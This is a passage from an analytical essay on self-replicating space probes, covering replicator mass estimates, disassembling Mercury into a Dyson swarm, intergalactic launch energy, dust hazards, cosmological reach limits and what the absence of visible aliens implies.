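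Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is the most optimistic of the designers. He called self-replicating probes "imminent" in 2022, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery 2025) again describes self-replication as a near-term capability. He aims to reduce the number of different things a replicator has to make. In his view, mining robots, drills, printers and assembly arms are all arrangements of electric motors and their controllers. A machine that could print motors and electronics from local materials could therefore make nearly everything else.

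For the electronics, Ellery would replace chips with vacuum tubes, the glass valves that early computers used. Tubes need only a handful of materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, and don't require the extreme purity that chips do. But they are bulky, and if each weighed a gram, a processor with ten billion switches (fewer than many current chips have) would weigh 10,000 tons, more than 20 times as much as Freitas's seed. Ellery would therefore arrange the tubes as analogue neural networks, which might do the same work with far fewer parts. The size of that reduction is crucial because he also wants the probe to plan, learn and interpret what it sees without help from home.

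His 2025 paper puts the main factory on a moon. Asteroids contain the right materials, but these are spread across different asteroids in different orbits. Loose rock and liquids are also much harder to handle where there is almost no gravity.

### How long a billion copies would take

Thirty doublings turn one machine into about 1.07 billion (2³⁰). The time this takes depends on how long each doubling lasts.

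| Replicator | One doubling | Thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Gut bacterium in ideal conditions | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Lunar plant that makes its own mass in metal products (a design NASA cites) | 6 days | 6 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 year | 30 years |
| Freitas's probe, as Armstrong and Sandberg report it | 500 years | 15,000 years |

The second row is generous, since producing a plant's mass in metal products isn't the same as building a second plant. The last row is too fast for Freitas's design. Each of his seeds needs 500 years to become a factory and another 500 to produce its first starship, after which it produces one every 500 years. The total therefore follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) and passes a billion after about 22,000 years, not counting travel.

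Replicators can't keep doubling for long in one place. If NASA's 100-ton factory doubled every year, the factories would outweigh the Moon within 60 years. In practice, a shortage of power, space or some scarce element would stop the doubling much earlier. To keep growing, replicators have to spread out, and then travel time also affects how fast they grow.

Ellery (2022) calculates that if every probe built two more, 24 generations would produce 424 billion, more than the number of stars in the Milky Way by most estimates. He expects copying to take a few years at most, so settling the galaxy would take roughly as long as crossing it, about a million years at a tenth of the speed of light. That is right if copying is as quick as he hopes, or if the probes make long journeys. But if they cross the galaxy in 10,000 hops of ten light-years each, every hop takes 100 years and, at Freitas's pace,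 building the next probe takes another 1,000. The crossing would then take 11 million years. That is still short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years, but a rival with faster factories could reach most of the same stars first.

### Five hundred tons or thirty grams

Armstrong and Sandberg treat Freitas's 500 tons as an upper limit on the mass of a replicator, and then assume a mass of 30 grams. The first figure is about 17 million times the second. This difference greatly affects the resources needed for expansion, because the fuel a probe needs to slow down grows in proportion to what it carries.

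One of their reasons is that information weighs very little. DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and they cite an estimate of 2.4 × 10²¹ bits for all the data in the human world. At that density, all that data would weigh less than three grams. The blueprints for a factory and the software to run it would weigh even less.

Armstrong and Sandberg also base their mass estimate on living things. The bacterium E. coli weighs less than a trillionth of a gram and copies itself in many different environments. The smallest seeds weigh about a millionth of a gram and grow into whole plants. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and they describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. A probe would probably land on an asteroid, where conditions are much harsher, but it would have lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. Allowing for all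 this, they think a total mass of 30 grams is reasonable, including the AI and the arms.

The argument rests on the assumption that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature. Armstrong and Sandberg apply it to "the next few millennia", a much longer period than Ellery considers. The assumption seems fair over that timescale. Biology proves that self-replication is physically possible, that very small objects can do it, and that a tiny object can contain the instructions for a very large one.

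An acorn grows in soil that other organisms have spent millions of years making, and it gets carbon from the air and water from the rain. Its growth into an oak therefore doesn't prove that a small object could start from bare rock in a vacuum and build a shipyard. An oak is also made mostly of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen, while a probe would have to smelt titanium and build rocket engines. The comparison with nature is less encouraging for the AI, because a human brain weighs about 1,400 grams. A 30-gram replicator could perhaps start with very simple controls and build a larger computer after landing, but it would then have to carry out its first and most delicate steps without much intelligence.

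Humans are a better precedent than acorns for the industrial part. NASA's team remarked that humans are the most compact general-purpose self-replicating systems we know of. They got from stone tools to chip factories, but this took hundreds of thousands of years and relied on a planet with breathable air, edible plants and rich ores. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying couples, life support and an onboard factory would already count as a self-replicating probe, although it would weigh thousands of tons.

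The upper limit is also less certain than it looks. They call Freitas's assumptions extraordinarily conservative, but he didn't have a complete list of machines that could make all their own parts. The smallest such set could weigh 50,000 tons without contradicting anything in his paper. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) criticises picturing a replicator as a sort of bacterium, one machine that does everything, and proposes a collection of different robots that can replicate together. The mass then depends on how many kinds of robot the collection needs, and we can learn little about that from a seed or a cell. A thirty-gram replicator may be possible one day, but a case for expansion is much safer if it still works with one that weighs hundreds or thousands of tons.

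### What engineers have built

Engineers have demonstrated several of the steps separately. RepRap, a 3D printer, can make many of its own plastic parts. Astronauts have had a plastic printer on the International Space Station since 2016. The Japanese probe Hayabusa2 brought back about 5 grams of one asteroid in 2020, and the American OSIRIS-REx brought back about 120 grams of another in 2023. But Borgue and Hein's probe would need at least 47 kg of material for every copy.

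Ellery's group has come closest to the difficult middle of the process. *Cosmic Clue*, a newsletter article about his work, reports that the group has extracted aluminium from simulated lunar soil and printed hardware from it. The group has also printed a working electric motor, though it needed some assembly by hand. These results are useful, but in 2022 the group had not yet printed the vacuum tubes, the electronics meant to fill the usual gap in closure, so "imminent" seems much too strong a word for its self-replicating machine.

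Borgue and Hein thought in 2020 that their partial replicator could fly within ten years. They named AI, 3D printing and asteroid mining as the three technologies holding back a complete one. AI has improved a lot since then, which should help with design and planning at least. Ellery (2025) doubts that today's language models could run such a machine, because they don't learn by sensing and moving things in the physical world. He would combine neural networks with explicit rules. Even a perfect controller would need a way to make its own replacement parts.

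An experiment on Earth could measure progress better than any of these separate demonstrations. Engineers could give a set of machines crushed rock and sunlight, let them build as much of a second set as they can, and weigh whatever people have to add to complete it. They could then repeat the test with the second set, because a probe would need a replicator whose copies can also replicate.

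## Collecting the Sun's power and launching probes to other galaxies

A power that ruled the solar system and had a working replicator would still need a lot of energy to reach other galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy the probes could reach. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, which powers launchers that fire probes straight at hundreds of millions of galaxies.

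Nobody can build any of this yet, so researchers study it through exploratory engineering. They look for machines that are far beyond present technology but break no known law of physics, and ask whether later engineers could plausibly build them. Checking a design against known physics is fairly easy, but it is much harder to say when anyone could build it, or by what steps.

To fill that gap, they assume that people will eventually match anything in nature, as with the 30-gram replicator, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. A major government could probably set up a small mine on Mercury today, at great expense, and launch the ore into orbit. If the mine could run and expand itself, it could in time consume the planet, so the size of the job would not be an obstacle in itself.

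### Taking Mercury apart

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025) estimates that a Dyson sphere built as a solid shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would need a material about seven times as strong for its weight as graphene. A swarm of separate collectors avoids this problem because each one orbits the Sun. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, adds that the first collectors in a swarm can supply power for making the next ones.

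Armstrong and Sandberg would put the collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that size, comes to 3.92 kg per square metre, or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Most of it would form mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. They make five assumptions about the construction:

- It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
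- A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors arrives at the mine as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking up and refining rock, or is wasted.
- Turning the material into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

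A rough calculation shows why. About 9.2 billion watts of sunlight fall on the first square kilometre of collectors. A third of that is 3.05 billion watts, and a tenth of this, 305 million watts, lifts about 34 kg of material a second. Over five years this adds up to 5.4 million tons, half of which makes 680 square kilometres of collectors. If the collectors are built in five-year batches, their area therefore grows about 680-fold with each batch.

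| Year | Collector area | Share of the full swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 km² | almost none |
| 5 | 680 km² | almost none |
| 10 | 470,000 km² | almost none |
| 15 | 320 million km² | almost none |
| 20 | 220 billion km² | 0.0005% |
| 25 | 150 trillion km² | 0.35% |
| 30 | 42,000 trillion km² | 100% |

Because the collecting area grows so quickly, even bad guesses change the total time little. If a hundredth of the power went into lifting instead of a tenth, the area would grow 68-fold per batch and the job would take about 45 years. Starting with one square metre of panels would add only about ten years. But this growth depends on the new collectors powering further mining. If they couldn't, or if the mine couldn't make some essential part of them, the first square kilometre would have to supply all the power, and the job would take about 300 trillion years.

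### Heat, ore and collisions

Heat could break the loop. Near the end, a large part of the Sun's power would converge on Mercury, which has about a seventh of Earth's surface area. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if all the Sun's power turned to heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The highest known melting point of any material is around 4,000 kelvin.

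The power a surface can radiate rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a limit on temperature severely limits power. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The table shows how long this takes at different constant surface temperatures. thequantummilkman assumes that half the power goes to lifting and half becomes heat. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of a tenth for lifting, and assumes that the other nine-tenths all heats the planet.

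| Surface temperature | Half the power lifts | A tenth of the power lifts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K (the best materials melt) | 53 years | 480 years |
| 3,000 K (iron and rock boil) | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K (iron and rock melt) | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |

This objection seems to rule out the 31-year estimate, but it is a much weaker argument against the swarm itself. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on stiffer frames, so the collectors might be far lighter than 3.92 kg per square metre. If one per cent of Mercury were enough, lifting it would take about 1.7 per cent of the energy, and the 7,600 years would shrink to about 130. The builders could also refine the material in orbit, where they would have room for large radiators. They could mine asteroids too, as thequantummilkman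 suggests. Asteroids are spread out and cool more easily, but the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass.

Ore is a smaller difficulty. Mercury is about 70 per cent iron, but Smith notes that most of this is in the core and that the crust is only about 1 per cent iron. The first collectors would have to use the crust's silicon (29 per cent), magnesium (10 per cent) and aluminium (7 per cent) instead. Smith would rather build from Mars, which is cooler and easier to reach. Mars would suit a small swarm supplying Earth, but sunlight there is 23 times weaker than at Mercury. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg describes a "steampunk" fallback in case the elements for solar cells run short, in which iron mirrors would focus sunlight on boilers to drive turbines.

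A finished swarm could also destroy itself. Lacki (2025) calculates in *Ground to Dust* that in a full swarm with random orbits at Earth's distance, a typical collector would hit another within about two months. The fragments would then hit other collectors and could grind down the whole swarm in days. Sensible builders wouldn't choose random orbits, and *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes families of orbits stacked in parallel planes that could keep collisions to a minimum. Lacki still expects most swarms to need constant upkeep, because planets and sunlight slowly push the collectors off course. This upkeep would be much more demanding if the swarm had to run the launchers for thousands of years rather than a few hours.

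### Launching and stopping

The power for the launch could come from rockets or from machinery that stays behind. Rockets are very inefficient because they have to accelerate their own fuel. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change of speed, Δv, that a rocket can achieve:

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here c is the speed of light, u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass at the start and m₁ the mass at the end. Turned round, it gives the starting mass:

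m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (u/c)]

To stop from 80 per cent of light speed, a fusion rocket with an exhaust at 8.43 per cent of light speed must start with about 450,000 times its final mass. This ratio is e¹³, where 13 is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of 0.8 (1.10) divided by 0.0843. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of nearly 14 tons just to stop. If the probe also had to launch itself, the ratio would apply twice and it would weigh about 6 million tons.

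Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use fixed launchers and save the rocket for braking. Their main candidate is the coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that pull the probe forward one after another without touching it. In theory, coilguns can turn almost all their electricity into motion, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume only half is converted. Even if a probe accelerated at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, it would need a track about 61 million kilometres long, more than Mercury's average distance from the Sun, to reach 80 per cent of light speed.

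Sandberg told MIRI that such launchers looked "feasible but cumbersome", and that lasers might be better. A laser pushes a reflective probe with light and needs no track. But the beam spreads out, loses energy as the probe moves away from it, and heats any mirror that isn't perfect. Sandberg thought a long line of thin, free-floating lenses could keep the beam narrow, but the idea still needed full simulation.

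The speed from which a probe can stop depends on its fuel. After allowing for tanks and engines, the plan assumes an exhaust speed of 4 per cent of light speed for fission and 57 per cent for antimatter. A fission rocket able to stop from 99 per cent of light speed would weigh 2.9 × 10²⁷ kg, more than Jupiter, so the plan pairs each fuel with a speed from which it can practically stop a probe.

| Braking method | Launch speed | Probe carrying 30 g | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g | Launch time, 500 tons |
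|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No braking rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

One probe per galaxy is enough in principle, because it can build a swarm on arrival and send its own probes to the other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star in range. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could reduce the energy needed by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand.

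### Six hours or 11,400 years

The six-hour figure is for the fusion case. A 15-ton probe at 80 per cent of light speed has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes, which together need 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The swarm converts a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the launchers deliver half of that to the probes, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

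This is best understood as a measure of energy, since a real launch at that rate would mean firing 70,000 probes every second. The launchers would also have to shed as much energy in heat as they gave the probes. But the launch doesn't need to be that fast. A swarm that collected a hundredth as much sunlight could launch all the probes in 25 days, and a civilisation that wanted most of its power for other things could spread the launch over centuries.

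The mass of the replicator matters far more. If it is 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the project needs 16.7 million times as much energy and takes 11,400 years instead of six hours, and each fusion probe weighs 250 million tons. Armstrong and Sandberg fairly call this time insignificant on a cosmic scale, but it is more than twice as long as writing has existed. Some institution would have to keep a full swarm working and devote all its power to the project throughout.

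A heavy replicator also rules out fission rockets. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that Mercury might contain 3 × 10¹⁵ kg of uranium, but only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope their rocket burns. Probes carrying 30 grams would use roughly a third of the uranium-235, while probes carrying 500 tons would need about five million times the available amount.

In the antimatter case, the plan counts the energy stored in the antimatter but not the energy lost in making it. If factories achieved 1 per cent efficiency, the launch would take about 35 hours instead of 2.3, which is still short. Present methods are far less efficient than that.

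The paper identifies rocket performance and dust as its two weakest assumptions. Halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio of starting mass to final mass. Sandberg told MIRI that with 500-ton replicators, a fusion reactor 45 per cent less efficient would stretch the launch to a billion years. The rocket equation gives about half that time if the exhaust is 45 per cent slower. Either way, a plan that depends on heavy replicators and rocket braking has almost no margin for error.

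A better way to brake would restore the margin. A magnetic sail is a large superconducting loop whose field pushes against charged particles, so that thin gas slows the probe. Sandberg cites a calculation that it could slow a probe from 99 per cent of light speed to ordinary planetary speeds in about two centuries. The sail would do little in the near-empty space between galaxies, but the probe would travel only a few hundred light-years while braking, so it could slow down within a galaxy. If the sail worked and weighed little, the last row of the table would apply, and even 500-ton replicators could leave within 754 years. The probe would still need a source of power that survived the journey.

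The expansion of space also slows a coasting probe, reducing its momentum in inverse proportion to the growth in distances. A probe that left at 99 per cent of light speed would still be moving at 71 per cent after distances had stretched sevenfold. That much expansion takes more than 30 billion years, so the slowing could only help with the most distant targets.

### Dust

At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with about 800,000 joules, which Armstrong and Sandberg compare to a grenade. They assume that a probe can survive and repair anything up to that size, and that anything larger destroys it. They don't add a shield, and simply send enough probes for one to get through. The number they need for each galaxy is

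R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous specks in each unit of volume. The product dAρ is the average number of fatal hits on one journey, and the chance of having none is exp(−dAρ). For a probe with a front of one square centimetre that travels 4.09 billion parsecs (13.3 billion light-years), the average is about 3.4 hits. That makes R about 31, which they round up to 40.

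They say that 40 probes guarantee an arrival, but sending 31 only makes the average number of survivors one. With 40 probes, a galaxy at the maximum distance has about a 27 per cent chance of receiving none. Reducing that to 1 per cent would take about 140 probes. Sending that many would be easy, since the antimatter launch would then take eight hours.

The fusion case has a more serious problem. Its 15-ton probe would be 150 kilometres long if it had the density of water and a front of one square centimetre. On the same model of dust, a more practical probe with a front of one square metre would take about 3,000 grenade-sized hits on the longest journeys. A 15-ton ship could carry armour and might survive the hits, since they would come millions of years apart. But sending only two probes per galaxy would then depend on armour that Armstrong and Sandberg haven't designed.

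The amount of dust between galaxies also matters. They warn that ten times as much would make it hard to travel beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way and its few dozen nearest neighbours. But Sandberg told MIRI that a single probe could travel about 3.9 billion light-years (1,194 million parsecs), and that doubling the dust would halve the distance. By their own formula, then, ten times as much dust would still leave a range of about 390 million light-years, enough to reach roughly 100,000 galaxies. Settlers could go on from those, so the expansion would continue beyond the Local Group, though it would need many more stages.

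Inside a galaxy the dust can be a few million times denser, and Sandberg puts the safe distance there at only about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light-years. Most of the Milky Way's dust lies in a disc about 3,000 light-years thick, so a probe could leave through the top or bottom of the disc and travel long distances in the cleaner space outside. The plan allows for staging posts a few thousand parsecs from the galaxy. Going more slowly might also help, since specks do much less damage below a tenth of light speed.

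Research on much shorter journeys gives some idea of the damage. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) considers a swarm of small probes travelling at a fifth of light speed to the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away. It cites an estimate that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of a probe on the way, and calculates that a thin probe flying edge-on would take a small hit every 3.2 seconds. At the same rate of wear, a probe travelling the 1,500 light-years from the middle of the disc to its edge would lose about 18 centimetres. It could carry that much shielding if it was narrow enough.

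Gas does some damage too. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) found that heavy atoms could damage quartz to a depth of about a tenth of a millimetre, while graphite would conduct the heat away fast enough to prevent this. Much less is known about impacts close to light speed. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) reports that there is no theory of how dust grains at such speeds damage solid targets, and suggests protecting the front of the ship with a layer of ice that the ship keeps regrowing. Astronomers also know little about the larger grains, which are rare and hard to observe. Sandberg made studying those grains his highest priority for further work.

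### Lasting the journey

Even Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe at 80 per cent of light speed would take about 3 million years to reach it. The most distant targets would take billions of years to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe's contents can stay inert between stars, they can probably do so between galaxies too. This does not seem to follow, because a part that lasts 10,000 years may still fail within 10 million.

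Some fuels would decay during the trip. The proposed fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, and half of any stock of tritium decays in about 12 years, so practically none would be left after the 3 million years it takes to reach Andromeda. A probe could instead carry lithium and make tritium from it on arrival, or burn deuterium alone, which is stable. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so it would last as far as Andromeda, but a fission probe that travelled for two billion years would arrive with about a seventh of its fuel. Antimatter doesn't decay, but the probe would have to keep it from touching ordinary matter for the whole trip.

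In *The Edges of Our Universe*, a study of how far a civilisation could ever travel, Ord (2021) lists three ways a spacecraft might survive: resisting damage, repairing itself or carrying spares. High speed helps a little, because time passes seven times more slowly on board a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed. None of these methods conflicts with known physics, but nobody has run a machine unattended in space for even a century. The case for reaching nearby galaxies is therefore much stronger than the case for reaching the most distant ones in a single flight.

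### How far anything could get

A probe could not reach every galaxy, because the space between distant galaxies is growing at an accelerating rate. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the standard model of cosmology, the density of dark energy never changes, and in the long run all large distances double every 12 billion years.

To find the limit, it helps to measure distances as they are today and to ignore later stretching. Suppose the doubling has already settled into its long-run pace. A light beam that leaves now covers a light-year of today's distances in its first year, but after 12 billion years each of those light-years has stretched to two, so the beam takes twice as long to cross one. After 24 billion years it takes four times as long. If H is the rate of expansion, the total distance is

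D = ∫ c e^(−Ht) dt = c/H

which is 17.3 billion light-years for a 12-billion-year doubling time. The beam covers half of this in the first 12 billion years, half of what is left in the next 12, and so on, but it never gets any further.

The expansion of space hasn't quite settled into that pace, and Ord puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light-years. The region within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Astronomers can see the rest as they were long ago, but nothing sent now will ever reach them. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), this is true of most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of distant space.

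Ord's 20 billion galaxies are nearly five times as many as Armstrong and Sandberg's 4.13 billion, partly because Ord counts fainter galaxies and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so they slow down as space expands. A probe that periodically stopped to refuel and accelerate again could keep its average speed close to its top speed. Its range would then be 16.5 billion light-years multiplied by its average speed as a fraction of light speed.

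| Speed | Range in a single coast | Range with repeated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light-years | 8.2 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 13.2 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 16.3 billion |

For a probe travelling at half the speed of light, repeated acceleration doubles the range and so increases the reachable volume about eightfold. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights, which need only a few generations of replicators. At least for slow probes, however, direct flights miss most of the galaxies that could be reached with repeated acceleration.

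The reachable universe also loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. Ord calculates that a delay of 50 million years would put about 1 per cent of it out of reach, a billion years about 20 per cent and ten billion years about 80 per cent. After about 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group would be within reach. If 500-ton replicators delayed the launch by 11,400 years, about 34,000 of 20 billion galaxies would be lost. A singleton with no rivals could reasonably wait for lighter replicators or faster probes, because a small gain in speed would soon make up for the loss.

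A settler who wanted to return home, or even send a message back, would have a much smaller range. Even at the speed of light, nothing could return from more than 8.2 billion light-years away. About an eighth of the reachable universe lies within that distance.

All these limits assume that the density of dark energy stays the same, and recent observations have cast some doubt on that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has mapped millions of galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that DESI's results, combined with other data, point to dark energy that changes over time. No single dataset seems to be responsible for this result, but the strength of the evidence varies with the data and methods. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey also don't quite fit the standard model of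 cosmology, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

A modest change in dark energy would matter little. Ord explains that only a finite number of galaxies are reachable as long as the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, this limit would disappear, and a patient civilisation could keep reaching new galaxies indefinitely. If dark energy grew stronger, it might eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, leaving a civilisation much less time to spread.

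Expansion might also reverse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model of weakening dark energy to the data and found a 93.8 per cent probability that the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse. That figure applies only under the chosen model and starting assumptions, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes such a collapse as a remote possibility. In a collapsing universe, a probe's range would depend on how much time was left, so the loss from waiting millions of years for a better probe might no longer be so small.

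## What the absence of visible aliens tells us

If probes from Earth could fill a galaxy, probes from an older civilisation could have filled this one before humans evolved. The astronomer Michael Hart made this argument in 1975. Frank Tipler, a physicist, extended it to self-replicating machines in 1980, in a paper titled "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist". The argument has four premises:

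1. Self-replicating probes can cross interstellar space and go on copying themselves.
2. Civilisations able to build such probes arose long before humans, and near enough to reach Earth.
3. At least one of them launched some.
4. If the probes had come, people would know.

Nobody has found any probes, so at least one premise must be false. Which one is false matters a great deal for humanity's prospects.

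| What may be false | Possible reason | What it would mean for expansion from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Such probes can work | Machines can't fully copy themselves, or can't survive the trip | Humanity can't do it either |
| Others came first | Humans are early, or alone | The territory is empty, at least for now |
| Somebody launched | Every civilisation refused, or died out before it could | It may be possible, but humanity would be the first exception |
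| People would know | The probes are hidden or quiet, or nobody has looked properly | The territory may already have an owner |

There has been enough time for a civilisation to spread through the galaxy. Hart calculated that one travelling at a tenth of light speed could do so in 650,000 years, or 2 million at most, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite longer estimates of 50 million to a billion years. They also report that three-quarters of the stars in the part of the galaxy best suited to life are older than the Sun.

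Vidal and colleagues nevertheless call the argument flawed, because people have barely searched for probes or traces of past visits. On Earth, erosion and the movement of the continents would probably have destroyed any artefact older than about four million years. This is a good objection to the claim that nothing has ever visited, but it does much less to explain the absence of a power that takes planets apart to build Dyson swarms, because Mercury is still intact.

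The absence of visible aliens is a serious argument against the feasibility of self-replicating probes only for people who expected many civilisations in the galaxy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that probes are feasible and a 50 per cent chance that older civilisations existed within reach, and assumes that the two together would have produced something obvious. Seeing nothing lowers the chance that probes are feasible from 50 to 33 per cent. If they had put the chance of older civilisations at only 10 per cent, the chance that probes are feasible would fall from 50 to 47 per cent.

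### From one galaxy to millions

If probes can cross between galaxies, any explanation for the absence of visible aliens has to cover every galaxy from which probes could have reached Earth, including the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about 2.6 million galaxies are close enough for probes travelling at half the speed of light to have arrived by now if they had set out two billion years ago.

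Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to the whole universe with a model that has only three parameters. These are the spawn rate λ (how often a typical galaxy produces a launch), the speed u at which the probes spread, and the earliest time at which anyone could have launched. Each launch starts a growing sphere, and every galaxy the sphere reaches changes permanently, so that no new observers like humans can arise there. The fraction of galaxies that probes have reached is

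f = 1 − exp(−X)

where X is the average number of launches that would have reached a given galaxy by now and, as with dust hitting a probe, exp(−X) is the chance of none. In a universe that wasn't expanding, X would be

X = λT + (π/3)nλu³T⁴

where T is the time since launches became possible and n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The first term counts launches from within the galaxy and the second counts those from elsewhere. The second grows with the fourth power of time because each sphere's volume grows with the cube of its age while new spheres keep appearing. Kipping's full version allows for the expansion of space and gives these results:

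| Speed | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe by today |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

The last figure is about one launch for every 100 quintillion (10²⁰) stars. By the same formula, ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of the universe, and a tenth as many would fill only 7 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate to within many powers of ten, so it would be a coincidence if it fell in that range. The universe would fill more slowly than Centauri Dreams suggests when it compares the halfway point to water coming to the boil. Even without the expansion of space, a universe half full today would need another seven billion years to reach 99.9 per cent.

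The figures also rule out less than they seem to. Observers like humans can only find themselves in galaxies that probes haven't reached, however few of those remain. Kipping considers two ways to account for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and humans' existence is then almost no evidence of how full the universe is. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. If civilisations arise more often where λ is high, the number of observers is proportional to λ multiplied by the share of galaxies still untouched. That product is greatest when probes have filled about 63 per cent of the universe.

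Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and the 63 per cent also depends on the assumption that launches increase in proportion to the number of civilisations. If launches are rare because the machines don't work, there could be any number of civilisations and no probes. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that nobody knows whether a real device could survive the journey and keep copying itself accurately. Kipping leaves out such complications to keep the model easy to interpret. The model therefore shows how rare successful launches must be if a typical galaxy is still untouched, but doesn't explain why.

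### Could everyone have refused?

In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler that a prudent civilisation wouldn't build such machines. Unrestrained replicators might consume the galaxy, including their makers' part of it, so anyone clever enough to build them would see the danger. (They also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt the replicators.)

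The usual answer is that every civilisation would have to refrain. If each of 1,000 civilisations had a 99 per cent chance of refusing for ever, the chance that all of them refused would be about 0.004 per cent. Kipping notes that other astronomers use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations of the silence that require every civilisation to make the same choice. But the calculation assumes that civilisations decide independently, and they might all refuse for the same reason if the danger is as plain as Sagan and Newman thought. A singleton that already controlled the galaxy could also forbid everyone else to launch. But it would need machines near every star to enforce the ban, so somebody would still have expanded, and humanity could expand only with its permission.

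Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, thinks some civilisations would expand quietly. In this account, the decisive threshold is industry in space that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from the home planet. Past that point, a civilisation can send probes as insurance using few of its resources. A 10 kg probe at 1 per cent of light speed carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. The probes would carry archives, instruments and perhaps genomes, copy themselves only under strict limits, and leave most starlight unused.

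Ivliev argues that launching probes is worthwhile when pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is the cost of the probes. This leaves out the risk that the probes themselves create, which was Sagan and Newman's point. Ivliev replies that replication could be slow and audited. Ivliev also thinks that partial replication would be enough, but probes that couldn't make all their own parts would run out of the rest long before they reached the millions of sites that Ivliev estimates.

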